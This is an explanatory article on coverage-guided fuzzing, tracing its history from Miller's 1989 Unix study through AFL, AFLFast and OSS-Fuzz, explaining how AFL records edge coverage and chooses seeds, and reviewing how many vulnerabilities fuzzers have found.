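# Coverage-Guided Fuzzing: How Mindless Search Finds Security Flaws, and Which Flaws It Misses

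## What is fuzzing, and in what sense is it mindless?

Fuzzing is a way to test software by running it on a very large number of automatically generated inputs, most of them malformed, and checking for failures such as crashes. The tool that does this is called a fuzzer. Programmers use fuzzers on code that reads data from outside, such as image viewers, font libraries, web browsers and network servers. Attackers use them too, because some of the bugs fuzzing finds would let an attacker take over the machine.

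*The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing*, a 2018 survey by Manès, Han and colleagues, defines fuzzing as running a program on inputs from a space that "protrudes" beyond the inputs the program expects. The definition doesn't require the inputs to be random, though in practice they usually are. In coverage-guided fuzzing, the best-known modern form, the fuzzer keeps the inputs that make the program run code it has not run before, and continues to change them.

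### Bugs, vulnerabilities and exploits

A bug is a mistake in a program that makes it behave differently than its developers intended. A vulnerability is a bug that someone could use to do something they aren't allowed to do, such as reading another person's files or running their own code on the machine. An exploit is an input or program that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Most bugs are not vulnerabilities, and many vulnerabilities never have an exploit written for them.

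The vulnerabilities that matter most for fuzzing are memory-safety errors, in which a program reads or writes memory that it has no business touching at that moment. The C language, in which programmers wrote much of the world's basic software, leaves it to the programmer to check that data fit the space set aside for them. Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989), in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, the study that gave fuzzing its name, print this fragment from cb, a Unix program that tidies the layout of C code:

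```
while ((cc = getch()) != c){
    string[j++] = cc;
    . . .
}
```

The loop reads one character at a time and puts each into the next slot of an array named `string`, until it reaches a particular closing character. It never compares `j`, the slot number, with the length of the array. If the array has 200 slots, the 201st character and every one after it go into the memory that follows. This is a buffer overflow. That memory may hold nothing important, in which case the program carries on normally. For some arrays, though, it includes the address at which the program will resume when the current routine ends, so whoever supplies the extra characters can control where the program goes next.

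The Internet worm of 1988 spread partly through `gets()`, a standard C routine that copies a line of input into an array and cannot check whether the line fits. Miller and colleagues crashed the ftp and telnet utilities through the same routine. A crash alone shows only that a program has a bug. The finger service answered requests from strangers across the network, so its unchecked copy was a vulnerability, and the overlong message that the worm sent was the exploit.

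Google's *Announcing OSS-Fuzz* (2016), the launch notice for a fuzzing service, similarly divides the bugs that fuzzers find into security vulnerabilities and stability bugs. Security vulnerabilities include buffer overflows and use-after-free errors, where a program keeps using memory it has already freed. Stability bugs include memory leaks and attempts to use a pointer that points to nothing. The division is rough, because the harm an overflow can do depends on what is stored next to the buffer.

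### From line noise to guided search

Fuzzing began when one of the three Unix researchers was working from home over a dial-up connection during a storm, and noise on the line added stray characters to what he typed. He expected the noise, but was surprised that it crashed standard Unix programs. Barton Miller made these crashes the subject of a project for his graduate operating systems course. The assignment sheet, dated autumn 1988, is still on the University of Wisconsin's website.

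The researchers' program, `fuzz`, generated streams of random characters, for most targets between 1,000 and 100,000 at a time, with and without unprintable ones. They fed these to 88 utilities across seven versions of Unix, though on one version they tested only the command shell. After each run, a script checked for the file that Unix leaves behind when a program crashes. On each system they tested widely, between 24 and 33 per cent of the programs crashed or hung. The lowest share was 12 of 49 on IBM's AIX, and the highest was 25 of 75 on Hewlett-Packard's machines. AIX had been through commercial product testing, which seems to have helped very little. The two most popular screen editors, vi and emacs, were among the programs that failed. The test was also lenient, because a program passed if it ended normally, whatever it had printed.

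In *Fuzz Revisited* (1995), Miller, Koski and colleagues found that every system they could compare was more reliable than before, though failure rates were still significant. In 2000 the group tested programs on Windows NT and Windows 2000, and random but valid mouse and keyboard events crashed or hung at least 45 per cent of them, according to Miller and Cooksey's later paper on Mac OS X.

Miller's generator got no feedback from the program it tested, so its thousandth stream was no more likely to do damage than its first. In 2007 Tavis Ormandy, a security researcher, measured which blocks of code each file in a large collection caused to run, and used the measurements to pick good starting files for ordinary fuzzing. His experiments were the chief inspiration for American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), according to the recollections of its author, Michał Zalewski, preserved in the *Historical Notes*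 of its successor project, AFL++. AFL, which appeared in 2013, added the feedback that Miller's generator lacked. It measures coverage on every run and uses any input that triggers a new jump in the code as a starting point for further changes.

Others soon built on the idea. *libFuzzer*, part of the widely used LLVM compiler project, runs the same sort of search in the same process as the library it tests. Google's OSS-Fuzz service, launched in 2016, continuously fuzzes important open-source projects, and at launch it already ran about four trillion test cases a week. In one early case, it found a new overflow in FreeType, a library that draws text on more than a billion devices, within hours of a developer's change. The maintainer fixed the overflow and OSS-Fuzz confirmed the fix the same day.

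### Black, grey and white boxes

Testers classify fuzzers by how much of the program's internals they can observe. A black-box fuzzer, such as Miller's `fuzz`, observes only the program's inputs and outputs. It may still use information about the input format, as Peach, a later black-box fuzzer, does. Peach works from a description of the input's structure but never inspects the code that reads it. *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026) reports in its review of fuzzer types that black-box fuzzing has trouble achieving high code coverage because it lacks knowledge of the program's structure.

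A white-box fuzzer analyses the program itself, usually by symbolic execution, which runs the program with unknowns in place of concrete inputs and solves equations to find inputs that make it follow a chosen path. This method is powerful but slow.

Grey-box fuzzers such as AFL and libFuzzer fall between the two. They collect a little information from each run, typically which jumps the program made, and keep it approximate for speed. Manès and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries are not sharp, since some black-box tools also collect a little information about their runs and white-box tools often use approximations.

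Wienczkowski (2026), in *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing*, writes that feedback-driven tools treat the program "as a behavioral black box". This is compatible with calling them grey-box, because a coverage record shows that jump number 4,071 happened inside the program but not whether that jump leads to a password check or a spelling correction.

### What "mindless" means

Fuzzing is mindless in three senses. First, a coverage-guided fuzzer has no model of what the program it tests is for. In *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* (2014), Zalewski gives AFL a text file containing the word "hello" and runs it on a program that decodes JPEG images. After about six hours on an eight-core machine, AFL had produced a valid image, blank and grey, 3 pixels wide and 784 tall. AFL contains nothing about image formats, and Zalewski had not tuned it for this library. He still describes the fuzzer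 as if it had a mind, writing that it "notices", "decides", and at one point has "realized" the significance of a file header. At each of those points, AFL compared the jumps from one run with a stored table, found a new entry, and saved a file.

The fuzzer also has no goal of breaking in. In the main loop described in AFL's documentation, whether a changed input joins the queue depends only on whether it caused a transition in the code that AFL had not recorded before. The search steers towards new behaviour rather than crashes, though AFL saves any crashing inputs it finds for a person to examine. The loop treats a crash that would let an attacker take over the machine much the same as one that merely closes a window.

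Finally, AFL is mindless in that it does not plan across steps. It builds new inputs from stored ones, so a long run can reach places that no single random change would. But it never takes a step to set up a later one. In *(kind of) new tool*, the post announcing AFL on a security mailing list, Zalewski (2014) described it as recording local transitions "without paying any explicit attention to global control flow", that is, to the overall route through the program.

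Zalewski chose this approach after trying a more sophisticated one. His 2007 fuzzer, Bunny, tried to work out how particular bits of the input related to the program's internal state. He abandoned it because every other target needed a tweak or two and it did not do much better than cruder tools. The *Historical Notes* explain that if instrumentation makes a tool ten times likelier to find a bug on each run but a hundred times slower, the user finds a tenth as many bugs per hour. This account comes from the developer whose approach won, and it predates much of the work on symbolic tools, but it does explain why he left out knowledge of the program by design rather than because of the technical limits of the time.

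Plenty of thought goes into a mindless search before the run begins. Zalewski picked the kinds of mutation by experiment, and AFL++'s *Technical Details* describes AFL as "a collection of hacks" that had worked in practice.

### What people supply

Each target also takes human thought, because somebody has to connect the fuzzer's bytes to the code. With libFuzzer, a programmer writes a short target function, called a harness, that takes the bytes and passes them to the library. Miller's group already needed something similar for screen editors, which require a terminal and will not run properly on a plain stream of characters. The researchers wrote a second program, `ptyjig`, that imitated a terminal.

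People also supply the seeds, the inputs that the fuzzer starts changing. AFL produced JPEG images starting from just the word "hello", but Zalewski says it would have less luck producing PNG images or non-trivial web pages that way. For formats like these, users do better to start with real files.

A fuzzer also uses an oracle, which Manès and colleagues define as a program that determines whether a run has violated a specific security policy. Miller's oracle checked for crashes and hangs, and it missed some errors. The VAX computers in the study let a program read through a null pointer, which refers to no valid data, while the Sun machines stopped it, so the same mistake could pass on one system and fail on the other. Modern fuzzers usually run with sanitizers, checks that the compiler adds to stop the program at the first illegal access. An ordinary run could easily have continued past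 the FreeType error, an illegal read of two bytes.

Any purpose in fuzzing comes from these three things and the choice of target. Gutmann (2016), in *Fuzzing Code with AFL*, advises programmers to fuzz their own applications before "someone else, possibly with less than good intentions" does. That person could use the same fuzzer, harness and seeds, and the search would run in the same way.

### Accident, blind search and the intelligent attacker

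Security engineers have long distinguished failures caused by chance from those caused by an enemy. The classic statement is Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995). They write that most engineering assumes a computer that is more or less good and a program that is probably fairly bad. They call this Murphy's computer, and Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, says the name refers to the random errors and mistakes that a reliable program has to withstand. Satan's computer is a network under an opponent's control, which may give answers that are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment".

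One of their examples is a British bank whose cash machines had to work at night while the mainframes were busy. The bank wrote each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip but did not link it to the account number. A criminal with a card-writing machine changed the account number on his own card to someone else's, typed his own PIN, and drew the victim's money. Scratches and magnets could have corrupted cards for decades without exposing that flaw. Researchers also missed similar flaws in published protocols they had studied. A flaw in one by Denning and Sacco went unnoticed for twelve years, and a flaw in one that Needham himself had helped design went unnoticed for seventeen.

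A fuzzer fits neither computer. Noise on a telephone line does not depend on the effects of earlier noise, whereas a coverage-guided fuzzer builds on every partial success, which is how it got from "hello" to a picture. Zalewski calls the odds of a traditional fuzzer doing that "astronomically low". A program that has survived years of ordinary accidents may therefore fail within hours under this kind of blind search.

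The bank's criminal, on the other hand, knew what an account number was and why he wanted a different one. A fuzzer changing bytes on the card might well have produced another customer's number, but the machine would have paid out normally, and an oracle that detects only crashes would have missed the flaw.

Miller's study contains all three kinds of pressure. The storm was the accident. The random generator was blind search in its simplest form, without feedback. One string it produced, `!o%8f`, crashed the VAX version of csh, a Unix command shell. The exclamation mark tells csh to repeat the last command that began with the characters after it. When csh found no such command, it put those characters into an error message and passed the message to a printing routine, which treated `%8f` as an instruction to print a number eight characters wide, although there was no number to print. Once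 the researchers understood this, they wrote a second string by hand, `!o%888888888f`, which specifies a number 888,888,888 characters wide. Most versions of csh hung on it, printing spaces.

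## How does code coverage turn random changes into a search that makes progress?

A coverage-guided fuzzer makes progress because it saves inputs that produce new coverage. Hundreds or thousands of times a second, AFL changes a seed, runs the program on the result and compares the coverage with that of earlier runs. AFL++ keeps the same cycle and refines most of its steps.

### One cycle of AFL

AFL keeps its corpus as a queue, oldest seed first, but it does not give every seed a turn. For each edge seen so far, it finds the seed that triggers the edge with the best combination of short running time and small file size. From these seeds it builds a small favoured set that still covers every edge. According to AFL++'s *Technical Details*, this set is usually five to ten times smaller than the queue. While favoured seeds are waiting for their first turn, AFL skips 99 per cent of the others.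 When none are waiting, it skips 95 per cent of the unfavoured seeds that have already had a turn and 75 per cent of those that have not.

Before using a seed, AFL trims it by deleting blocks of the file and keeping each deletion that leaves the coverage unchanged. This typically makes the file 5 to 20 per cent smaller.

AFL then decides how many changed copies of the seed to make, a number fuzzing researchers call the seed's energy. According to Fioraldi, Mantovani and colleagues in *Dissecting American Fuzzy Lop*, AFL multiplies this energy by 0.1 to 3 depending on running time, favoring fast seeds, and by 0.25 to 3 depending on how many edges the seed covers. Recently discovered seeds also get more energy. So do seeds many generations removed from the original file, because a fuzzer without feedback would have had trouble producing them.

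The mutations don't depend on what the bytes mean. AFL first works through the file in order, flipping single bits and then runs of up to 32. It also adds and subtracts numbers up to 35, and overwrites bytes with values that often cause trouble, such as 0, 1 and the largest number an integer can hold. If the user has supplied a dictionary of words from the file format, AFL tries those too. In the next stage, called havoc, AFL makes between 2 and 128 random changes on top of one another, including deleting and copying blocks. If a whole pass through the queue has turned up nothing new, AFL also splices seeds by joining part of one to part of another, then applies havoc to the result.

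AFL has to run the program for each changed copy, and starting a program takes time. AFL therefore starts it once, pauses it before it does any real work, and clones the paused process for every run. This usually makes testing fast programs 1.5 to 2 times as quick. AFL also stops any run that takes more than about five times as long as normal, on the reasoning that slow inputs add too little coverage to justify the extra time.

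### How AFL records coverage

To observe the program, AFL has a modified compiler insert a few instructions at each branch point. They amount to this:

```
slot = this_block XOR (last_block >> 1)
table[slot] = table[slot] + 1
last_block = this_block
```

Each block of straight-line code gets a random number during compilation. When a block runs, code inserted during compilation shifts the previous block's number, XORs the result with the current block's number, and adds one to the counter at the resulting position in a table. XOR compares two binary numbers digit by digit and writes a 1 wherever they differ. The shift, written `>> 1`, moves every binary digit one place to the right, which halves the number and drops any remainder.

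Suppose two blocks are numbered 12 (1100 in binary) and 10 (1010). On a jump from 12 to 10, the shifted previous number is 6 (0110), and 10 XOR 6 is 12, so AFL adds one to counter 12. On a jump from 10 to 12, the shifted previous number is 5 (0101), and 12 XOR 5 is 9, so AFL adds one to counter 9. Without the shift, both jumps would add to counter 6, and AFL could not tell them apart. All jumps from a block to itself would also share a single counter, counter 0.

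The table holds 65,536 one-byte counters. Zalewski chose this size so that two edges would rarely share a counter in a program of ordinary size, while AFL could still read the whole table in microseconds. By his figures, 0.75 per cent of edges collide in a program with 1,000 branches, 7 per cent with 10,000 and 30 per cent with 50,000. In the AFL++ documentation that Debian distributes, the developers warn that a new edge may go "completely unnoticed" if an edge already seen has the same counter, but that too large a table slows down every run. AFL++ now offers collision-free coverage for programs built with its own compiler tools.

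AFL sorts each counter into one of eight ranges instead of comparing exact counts: 1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31, 32–127, and 128 or more. If a loop runs 48 times instead of 47, the count stays in the same range and AFL ignores the difference, but if a piece of code runs twice where it had always run once, AFL treats that as new. The eight ranges fit into the eight bits of one byte, so AFL can compare a run with all earlier runs in a few fast operations.

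AFL keeps an input if the run took an edge that no earlier run had taken, or pushed an edge's count into a range that no earlier run had reached. Take a program with blocks A to E. One run goes A, B, C, D, E, and another goes A, B, C, A, E. The second run adds two new edges, from C to A and from A to E, so AFL keeps that input. A third run goes A, B, C, A, B, C, A, B, C, D, E. The route is new, but each of its edges appeared in an earlier run, so a fuzzer that recorded only edges would discard the input. AFL keeps it because the run took the edge from A to B three times, and earlier runs took it only once.

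Recording whole routes would be more exact, but there are too many of them. A loop that makes one two-way choice on each pass and runs 20 times has more than a million possible routes, and a fuzzer that saved an input for each would fill its queue with near-duplicates. Recording only blocks would lose too much, because the routes A, B, C, D, E and A, B, D, C, E would produce the same record. Zalewski argues that vulnerabilities tend to come more from unexpected jumps between pieces of code than from reaching a new piece. With AFL's compromise, the queue for most programs grows to between 1,000 and 10,000 seeds. New edges account for 10 to 30 per cent of them, and new hit-count ranges for the rest.

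### How AFL knows that something has gone wrong

AFL uses coverage to choose which inputs to keep changing, and a separate check, called an oracle, to detect failed runs. Its own oracle is crude and reports a failure only if the program crashes or runs past its time limit. AFL therefore treats a run as successful if an overflow occurs without causing a crash or timeout.

Sanitizers make such errors visible. People most often combine AFL with AddressSanitizer, which leaves forbidden gaps around a program's arrays and keeps a map of which bytes the program may use at any given moment. Before almost every read and write, code inserted by the compiler looks up the address in this map and stops the program if the address is off limits. When the program frees memory, the sanitizer marks it as forbidden for a while, which catches use-after-free errors. In the `cb` loop that Miller's group printed,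 writing a character just past the end of the array would hit a forbidden gap and stop the program, whatever the neighbouring memory held. Other sanitizers check for different errors, such as arithmetic results too large for the space set aside for them.

AddressSanitizer makes a program run roughly half as fast, but fuzzing with it finds errors that earlier fuzzing missed. In 2016 a post on the Fuzzing Project blog described running AFL with AddressSanitizer on ImageMagick, an image-conversion tool that others had already fuzzed more thoroughly. The seeds were copies of one tiny picture, converted into every format that ImageMagick could both read and write. AFL found an overflow in the code for one format and an illegal read in the code for another.

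AFL also sorts the crashing inputs it saves. It counts a crash as unique if the run included an edge that no earlier crash had, or lacked an edge that all earlier crashes shared. One bug can produce many unique crashes under this rule, because a program can reach the same bug by different paths.

### Four letters, one at a time

A very small program is enough to show why saving inputs matters so much. It reads four bytes and crashes only if they spell "bad!":

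```
if (s[0] == 'b')
  if (s[1] == 'a')
    if (s[2] == 'd')
      if (s[3] == '!')
        abort();
```

The program makes each check only if the previous one succeeded. The call to `abort()` ends the program immediately and represents a bug. The example comes from *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain* by Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury.

A fuzzer that guesses four random bytes on every run needs about 4.3 billion runs, on average, to find the one right combination. Each byte has 256 possible values, so there are 256 × 256 × 256 × 256 possible combinations.

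A simple coverage-guided fuzzer might start from the seed "zzzz". On each run it picks a seed uniformly at random from its corpus, picks one of the four positions, and replaces the byte there with a random one. It keeps any input that passes a further check. To reach an input beginning with "b", it has to pick the first position, a 1 in 4 chance, and then draw the right letter, a 1 in 256 chance. The combined chance is 1 in 1,024, so this takes 1,024 runs on average.

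The corpus then holds two seeds, "zzzz" and, say, "bzzz". Only "bzzz" can lead to the next letter in a single change, and the fuzzer draws it half the time, so the second letter takes 2,048 runs. Only one seed in three is useful for finding the third letter, and only one in four for the fourth.

| Seeds in the corpus | Letter needed | Average runs |
|---|---|---|
| zzzz | b | 1,024 |
| zzzz, bzzz | a | 2,048 |
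| zzzz, bzzz, bazz | d | 3,072 |
| zzzz, bzzz, bazz, badz | ! | 4,096 |
| **Total** | | **10,240** |

At 1,000 runs a second, random guessing takes about 50 days and the guided search takes about 10 seconds.

The guided fuzzer chooses its changes no more cleverly than a random guesser. If it threw away its results and always went back to "zzzz", it would never find the crash, because one change can correct only one letter. It makes progress because the program takes a new branch each time a letter is right, which lets the fuzzer detect a partial success. The fuzzer stores that input as a seed, preserving the letter while it looks for the next one. A random guesser has to get all four letters right in the same run, so the odds against it multiply with each letter. Because the guided fuzzer finds the letters one by one, its total is only the sum of the runs needed for each. For an eight-letter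 word checked in the same way, the guided search would need about 74,000 runs, or a little over a minute, while random guessing would need more than 500 million years.

The programmer wrote those checks to handle input, but they also happen to reveal when an input is partly correct. If the program compared all four bytes in a single step, a nearly correct input would produce the same coverage as a completely wrong one, and the guided fuzzer would again need billions of runs.

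Even checking the letters separately does not always let a fuzzer progress steadily. SWEN90006's *Code Coverage-Guided Fuzzing*, a set of university course notes, gives a version of the program whose four checks are side by side. Each correct letter adds one to a count, and the program crashes if the count reaches four. The notes estimate that finding the crash takes some thousands of runs, which is right for a fuzzer that detects every new route through the program. AFL, however, records edges and treats each edge as new only once. Suppose it has already saved "bzzz" for the letter "b" and "zazz" for the letter "a". When it then tries "bazz", every jump in the run is already on record, so it discards the input. The search can still succeed if the letters happen to arrive in a helpful order, or if havoc changes several bytes at once, but steady progress is no longer assured. The original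 example is so easy because its checks are nested, so an input can pass the check for "a" only if it already has "b".

Longer files also slow the search. If the same four bytes were at the start of a 1,000-byte file, a random change would hit the right position one time in 1,000, and the expected total would rise from 10,240 runs to 2.56 million, or about 43 minutes. This is why AFL trims its seeds.

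### From "hello" to a picture

The same climb happened in a real program in Zalewski's 2014 experiment, when AFL turned the word "hello" into a valid JPEG image. AFL names each file it saves after the change that produced it, so the file names in Zalewski's *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* show which changes led to the image.

The decoder rejected "hello" because its first two bytes were wrong. In the orderly pass, AFL replaced the "h" with −1, one of its stock troublesome values, which a byte stores as `ff` in hexadecimal. The decoder still rejected the file but took a slightly different path through its code, so AFL saved the input. This took about a millisecond. Working from that file, AFL's havoc stage soon changed the second byte to `d8`, giving the two bytes that open every JPEG file, `ff d8`. The decoder now accepted the header and reported that the file ended too early.

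After that, AFL found the other parts of the format one by one, such as the tables that tell the decoder how to unpack the image. The whole process took several hundred generations and several hundred million runs. AFL made the first seed that decoded into a picture, number 1,282 in the queue, by splicing two earlier seeds. It then used that picture as a seed and quickly produced a range of more interesting ones.

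One success with one decoder doesn't show how much the coverage feedback helped. Zalewski measured this by giving the fuzzer different amounts of feedback on `patch`, a Unix program that applies a list of changes to a text file. He reports the results in AFL++'s *Technical Details*. Each run began with a dummy text file, which covers 163 edges.

| Feedback | Edges reached | Furthest the fuzzer got |
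|---|---|---|
| None | 265 | First 4 bytes of a change list |
| New blocks | 1,130 | An almost valid change list |
| New edges | 2,070 | A valid list with one group of changes |
| New edges and hit counts | 2,597 | A valid list with four groups of changes |

The blind fuzzer had about as many runs as the guided ones but reached about a tenth of the edges that AFL's full method did. When Zalewski started from a valid change list, blind fuzzing reached 1,409 edges and the full method 2,040, a much smaller gap. He had switched off all the random stages for that test, so the two experiments are not strictly comparable. Still, it makes sense that feedback should matter most when the seed is poor, because a good seed has already passed many of the checks that a blind fuzzer would get stuck on. These are the developer's own measurements on a single program. In the second test, the full method found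 one crash and the others found none, which is too few to conclude anything from.

### Most of the effort goes to a few common paths

In the "bad!" example, the fuzzer wasted runs by choosing its seeds evenly. By the last letter, three runs in four start from seeds that can no longer help. If every run started from the newest seed, the search would need only 4 × 1,024 = 4,096 runs. In a real program, nobody knows in advance which seeds can still lead to new code. In 2016, Böhme and colleagues published AFLFast, a modified version of AFL designed to guess which ones can.

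Böhme and colleagues describe fuzzing as a Markov chain, a process that moves between states at random, with odds that depend only on its current state. Here each state is a path through the program, and p<sub>ij</sub> is the chance that changing the seed on path i gives an input that takes path j. The fuzzer needs 1/p<sub>ij</sub> changes on average to reach path j, so this is the ideal energy for the seed. That is 1,024 changes for each letter of "bad!". The model simplifies a little, because two inputs can take the same path and still have different chances of reaching the next one. Böhme and colleagues avoid this problem by tying each path to one stored seed.

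A fixed energy will usually be too high or too low. If the fuzzer makes 65,536 changes to each seed in turn, it needs about 262,000 runs to reach "bad!", 64 times as many as necessary. That is still far fewer than random guessing needs. The paper puts random guessing at five orders of magnitude worse than the ideal, though by its own figures the gap is about six orders, or a million to one.

In one experiment, AFL ran for ten minutes on `nm`, a tool that lists the names defined in a compiled program. About 30 per cent of the paths were taken by only one generated input, while another 10 per cent were each taken by between 1,000 and 100,000 inputs. These heavily used paths were often the ones on which the program rejects a malformed file. Suppose that 90 per cent of the changes to a valid image make it invalid, while 99.999 per cent of the changes to an invalid image leave it invalid. A few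 rounds of random changes to almost any starting file will then lead to the rejection code. As AFL adds seeds that lead back there, it spends more and more of its time on code it has already reached, which is one reason why long campaigns bring diminishing returns.

AFLFast keeps AFL's mutations and its rule for saving inputs. It changes the order in which seeds get their turn, and the energy each one receives:

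p(i) = min( (α(i) / β) × 2<sup>s(i)</sup> / f(i), M )

Here p(i) is the energy of seed i, meaning the number of changes to make to it, and α(i) is the score that AFL would have given it. Dividing by β, a constant greater than 1, keeps the first turn short. The number s(i) counts how often the fuzzer has picked this seed, so the energy doubles with every turn. The number f(i) counts how many generated inputs have taken the seed's path, so seeds on frequently taken paths get little energy. M is an upper limit. A seed on a rare path starts with few changes and gets more each time the fuzzer picks it, so it quickly reaches the energy it needs without overshooting by much.

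Starting from an empty file on `nm`, AFLFast found twice as many paths as AFL in ten minutes. In eight 24-hour runs, it found six vulnerabilities about seven times faster on average, and three more that AFL did not find. A team preparing for a DARPA hacking competition ran both tools on 150 test programs and reported that AFLFast exposed errors 19 times faster. In one run on those programs, AFLFast found seven errors that AFL missed, and AFL found four that AFLFast missed. AFLFast's developers argue that it can only find the same bugs sooner, because the chance that a given change leads to a given path is the same in both tools.

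The paper's other headline result, at least ten times as many unique crashes, deserves less weight. Under AFL's counting rule, `nm` produced more than 1,200 unique crashes, which the paper traced to nine vulnerabilities and three lesser bugs. Fuzzer comparisons also have a poor record in general. *SoK* (2024), a review of 150 fuzzing papers from leading conferences, found "a surprising disregard" of the guidelines for evaluating fuzzers. The AFLFast paper did at least repeat its runs and count real vulnerabilities.

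### Which design choices matter

For years other developers copied AFL's parts without checking how much each one helped. Fioraldi and colleagues tested nine of them by changing one at a time and comparing the result with the original. They used 25 programs with known bugs from FuzzBench, a benchmarking service, and ran each version on every program 20 times, for 23 hours each time. They summarise the results as an average score, where 100 would mean matching the best version on every program.

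The rule for keeping inputs turned out to be the most important choice. AFL uses novelty search, which keeps any input that does something new, even if that input covers little of the program overall. Other fuzzers have kept an input only if it beats the best total so far on some measure. With a simple measure of how much code each input ran, this rule scored 70.2 for bugs found, against 83.3 for AFL. A mixture of both rules scored 83.1, so adding the measure did not help on average.

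Maximising total coverage can go wrong. An image decoder might handle colour pictures with a lot of code and grey ones with a little. A fuzzer that maximised the total would settle on colour pictures and discard the first grey one, along with any bugs in the code for grey, whereas AFL would keep both. Zalewski had found something similar on `patch`, where keeping a single test case and improving its coverage did no better than blind fuzzing. Still, the maximising version was the best of the three on 4 of the 25 programs. On the PHP interpreter it was the only version that found any bugs, although it didn't increase coverage at all. This may be because the bugs were in code that the seeds already reached, and the other versions spent their time exploring elsewhere.

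Hit counts had mixed results. On the 25 programs with known bugs, AFL, which records hit counts, scored 74.4, and a version that recorded only edges scored 88.1. On a different set of 22 programs, where FuzzBench measures only coverage, AFL was slightly ahead, 99.6 to 98.0. The large gap for bugs comes from a handful of programs. AFL did better on six of the 25 and the edge-only version on five, but only two of AFL's wins were statistically significant, compared with four of the edge-only version's. Where hit counts hurt, the likely reason is that they fill the corpus with seeds that are too similar. Fioraldi and colleagues recommend running some copies of the fuzzer with hit counts and some without.

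Picking a small set of favoured seeds helps. AFL scored 87.0 with it and 81.9 without. The best version, at 90.1, still picked a small set but dropped AFL's preference for small, fast files. In many cases AFL did better when it set the energy at random than when it used its complex formula. This is consistent with the results for AFLFast, which replaced that formula with one based on how rare each path is.

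More recent work has also tried to improve how fuzzers choose seeds and mutations. *RandSet* (2026) picks its seeds from a randomly reduced corpus, and in one-hour tests on six programs it needed between 3 and 13 per cent of the stored seeds. *On Interaction Effects in Greybox Fuzzing* (2025) describes a fuzzer that chooses each mutation based on the previous one. It did better than a variant without this guidance on every program tested, but using the last two mutations made it perform worse.

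Coverage feedback may matter less when the inputs are good to begin with, as in Zalewski's second test on `patch`. Vikram (2026), in *Fuzzing with Agents?*, tested this with input generators, which are programs that produce random but well-formed inputs, such as valid source code for a compiler. An AI coding agent read the code of seven Java libraries and wrote a generator for each. Adding coverage guidance and mutation to human-written generators for the same libraries increased the amount of code reached by a statistically significant margin. Adding them to the agent's generators typically increased it by less than 3 per cent, which was not significant. The agent had already read the program's checks and written generators to satisfy them, so coverage feedback could add little. The study measured coverage rather than bugs, and the agent needed the source code and a good deal of computation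 before fuzzing could begin, whereas AFL needs only a seed.

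## How many real vulnerabilities has it found?

Coverage-guided fuzzers have found more than ten thousand probable vulnerabilities in open-source software. Most of the public evidence comes from two Google services. OSS-Fuzz tests ordinary programs and libraries, and syzbot tests the Linux kernel, the part of the operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs from interfering with each other.

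### The running totals

Google's OSS-Fuzz had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs in 1,000 projects by May 2025, according to its project page. A September 2026 copy of the page has the same figures, so the total is probably higher by now. In the service's issue tracker, each report is either a bug or a vulnerability, so the two figures appear to count different reports, with vulnerabilities making up about one in five.

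In *OSS-Fuzz*, published in May 2017, five months after the launch, Chang, Arya and colleagues reported over 1,000 bugs in 47 projects and called 264 of them "potential security vulnerabilities". Google omits the word "potential" from its current total, although OSS-Fuzz still files its reports automatically, before anyone has tried to attack a program through the flaw. The total had passed 10,000 by August 2023 and grew by roughly 3,000 over the next 21 months.

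Syzbot runs syzkaller, a coverage-guided fuzzer whose inputs are sequences of system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel. Nogikh, Potapenko and colleagues, who develop syzbot at Google, say in *Syzbot BoF* (2025) that it has reported more than 13,500 bugs to kernel mailing lists since 2017. Many findings never reach those lists. Nogikh's *Syzbot* (2023) counted about 17,000 findings, of which about 6,000 had gone to the main kernel list. Developers had fixed over 7,000 syzbot bugs by April 2026, according to *Beyond Crash-to-Patch* (2026), a paper on kernel repairs.

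*SyzHarness* (2026), a paper on reproducing kernel bugs, credits syzkaller with "over 7,000 vulnerabilities" in Linux. This is probably the same total of bugs, described as vulnerabilities. Nobody has shown that all 7,000 would help an attacker.

One stricter measure is the number of flaws with an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (Ding and Le Goues, 2021) found that people rarely file CVE entries for the vulnerabilities that OSS-Fuzz finds, so this count would leave out many of them.

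Attackers use only a small fraction of known vulnerabilities. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports Google's figures of more than 10,000 new disclosures a month in July and August 2026 and an average of 18 exploited vulnerabilities a month that year, or about 0.2 per cent. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports a share of about 1.3 per cent from VulnCheck, a security firm. The two counts evidently use different methods, and neither separates out the flaws that fuzzers found. If those flaws were typical, attackers would have used between about 25 and 170 of OSS-Fuzz's 13,000. The real number may well be lower, because OSS-Fuzz keeps each report private for 90 days or until developers fix the bug. A flaw that nobody exploited may have been harmless, or developers may have fixed it in time.

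### How the yield changes as a campaign ages

In *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing*, Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2025) collected OSS-Fuzz's records from March 2017 to January 2025. They kept the 878 projects with at least 365 coverage measurements, which gave them about 1.12 million fuzzing sessions. They counted sessions from OSS-Fuzz's build logs, and about 98 per cent of projects have one session a day. They report that a session typically lasts about ten minutes, but that figure comes from Google's guide to testing individual code changes, and OSS-Fuzz may fuzz each build for much longer.

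The researchers calculated the share of projects in which the fuzzer found at least one bug in the first session, the second, and so on. The share fell from 36 per cent in the first session to 20 per cent in the second and 4.9 per cent by the 26th. After that it stayed around a median of 2.19 per cent, drifting slowly down. At that rate, a project with one session a day would have about eight sessions a year that find a bug.

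The early peak comes from bugs that were in the code before fuzzing began. Many of the later bugs are new. Shirai and colleagues cite an earlier study that found recent code changes had introduced 77 per cent of OSS-Fuzz bugs. Their own rates count a session that found ten bugs the same as one that found a single bug, and they exclude every report that developers had not fixed. Ding and Le Goues analysed 23,907 OSS-Fuzz bugs in 316 projects and found that bug discovery in individual campaigns is much less smooth than the average, with sudden spikes that may surprise developers.

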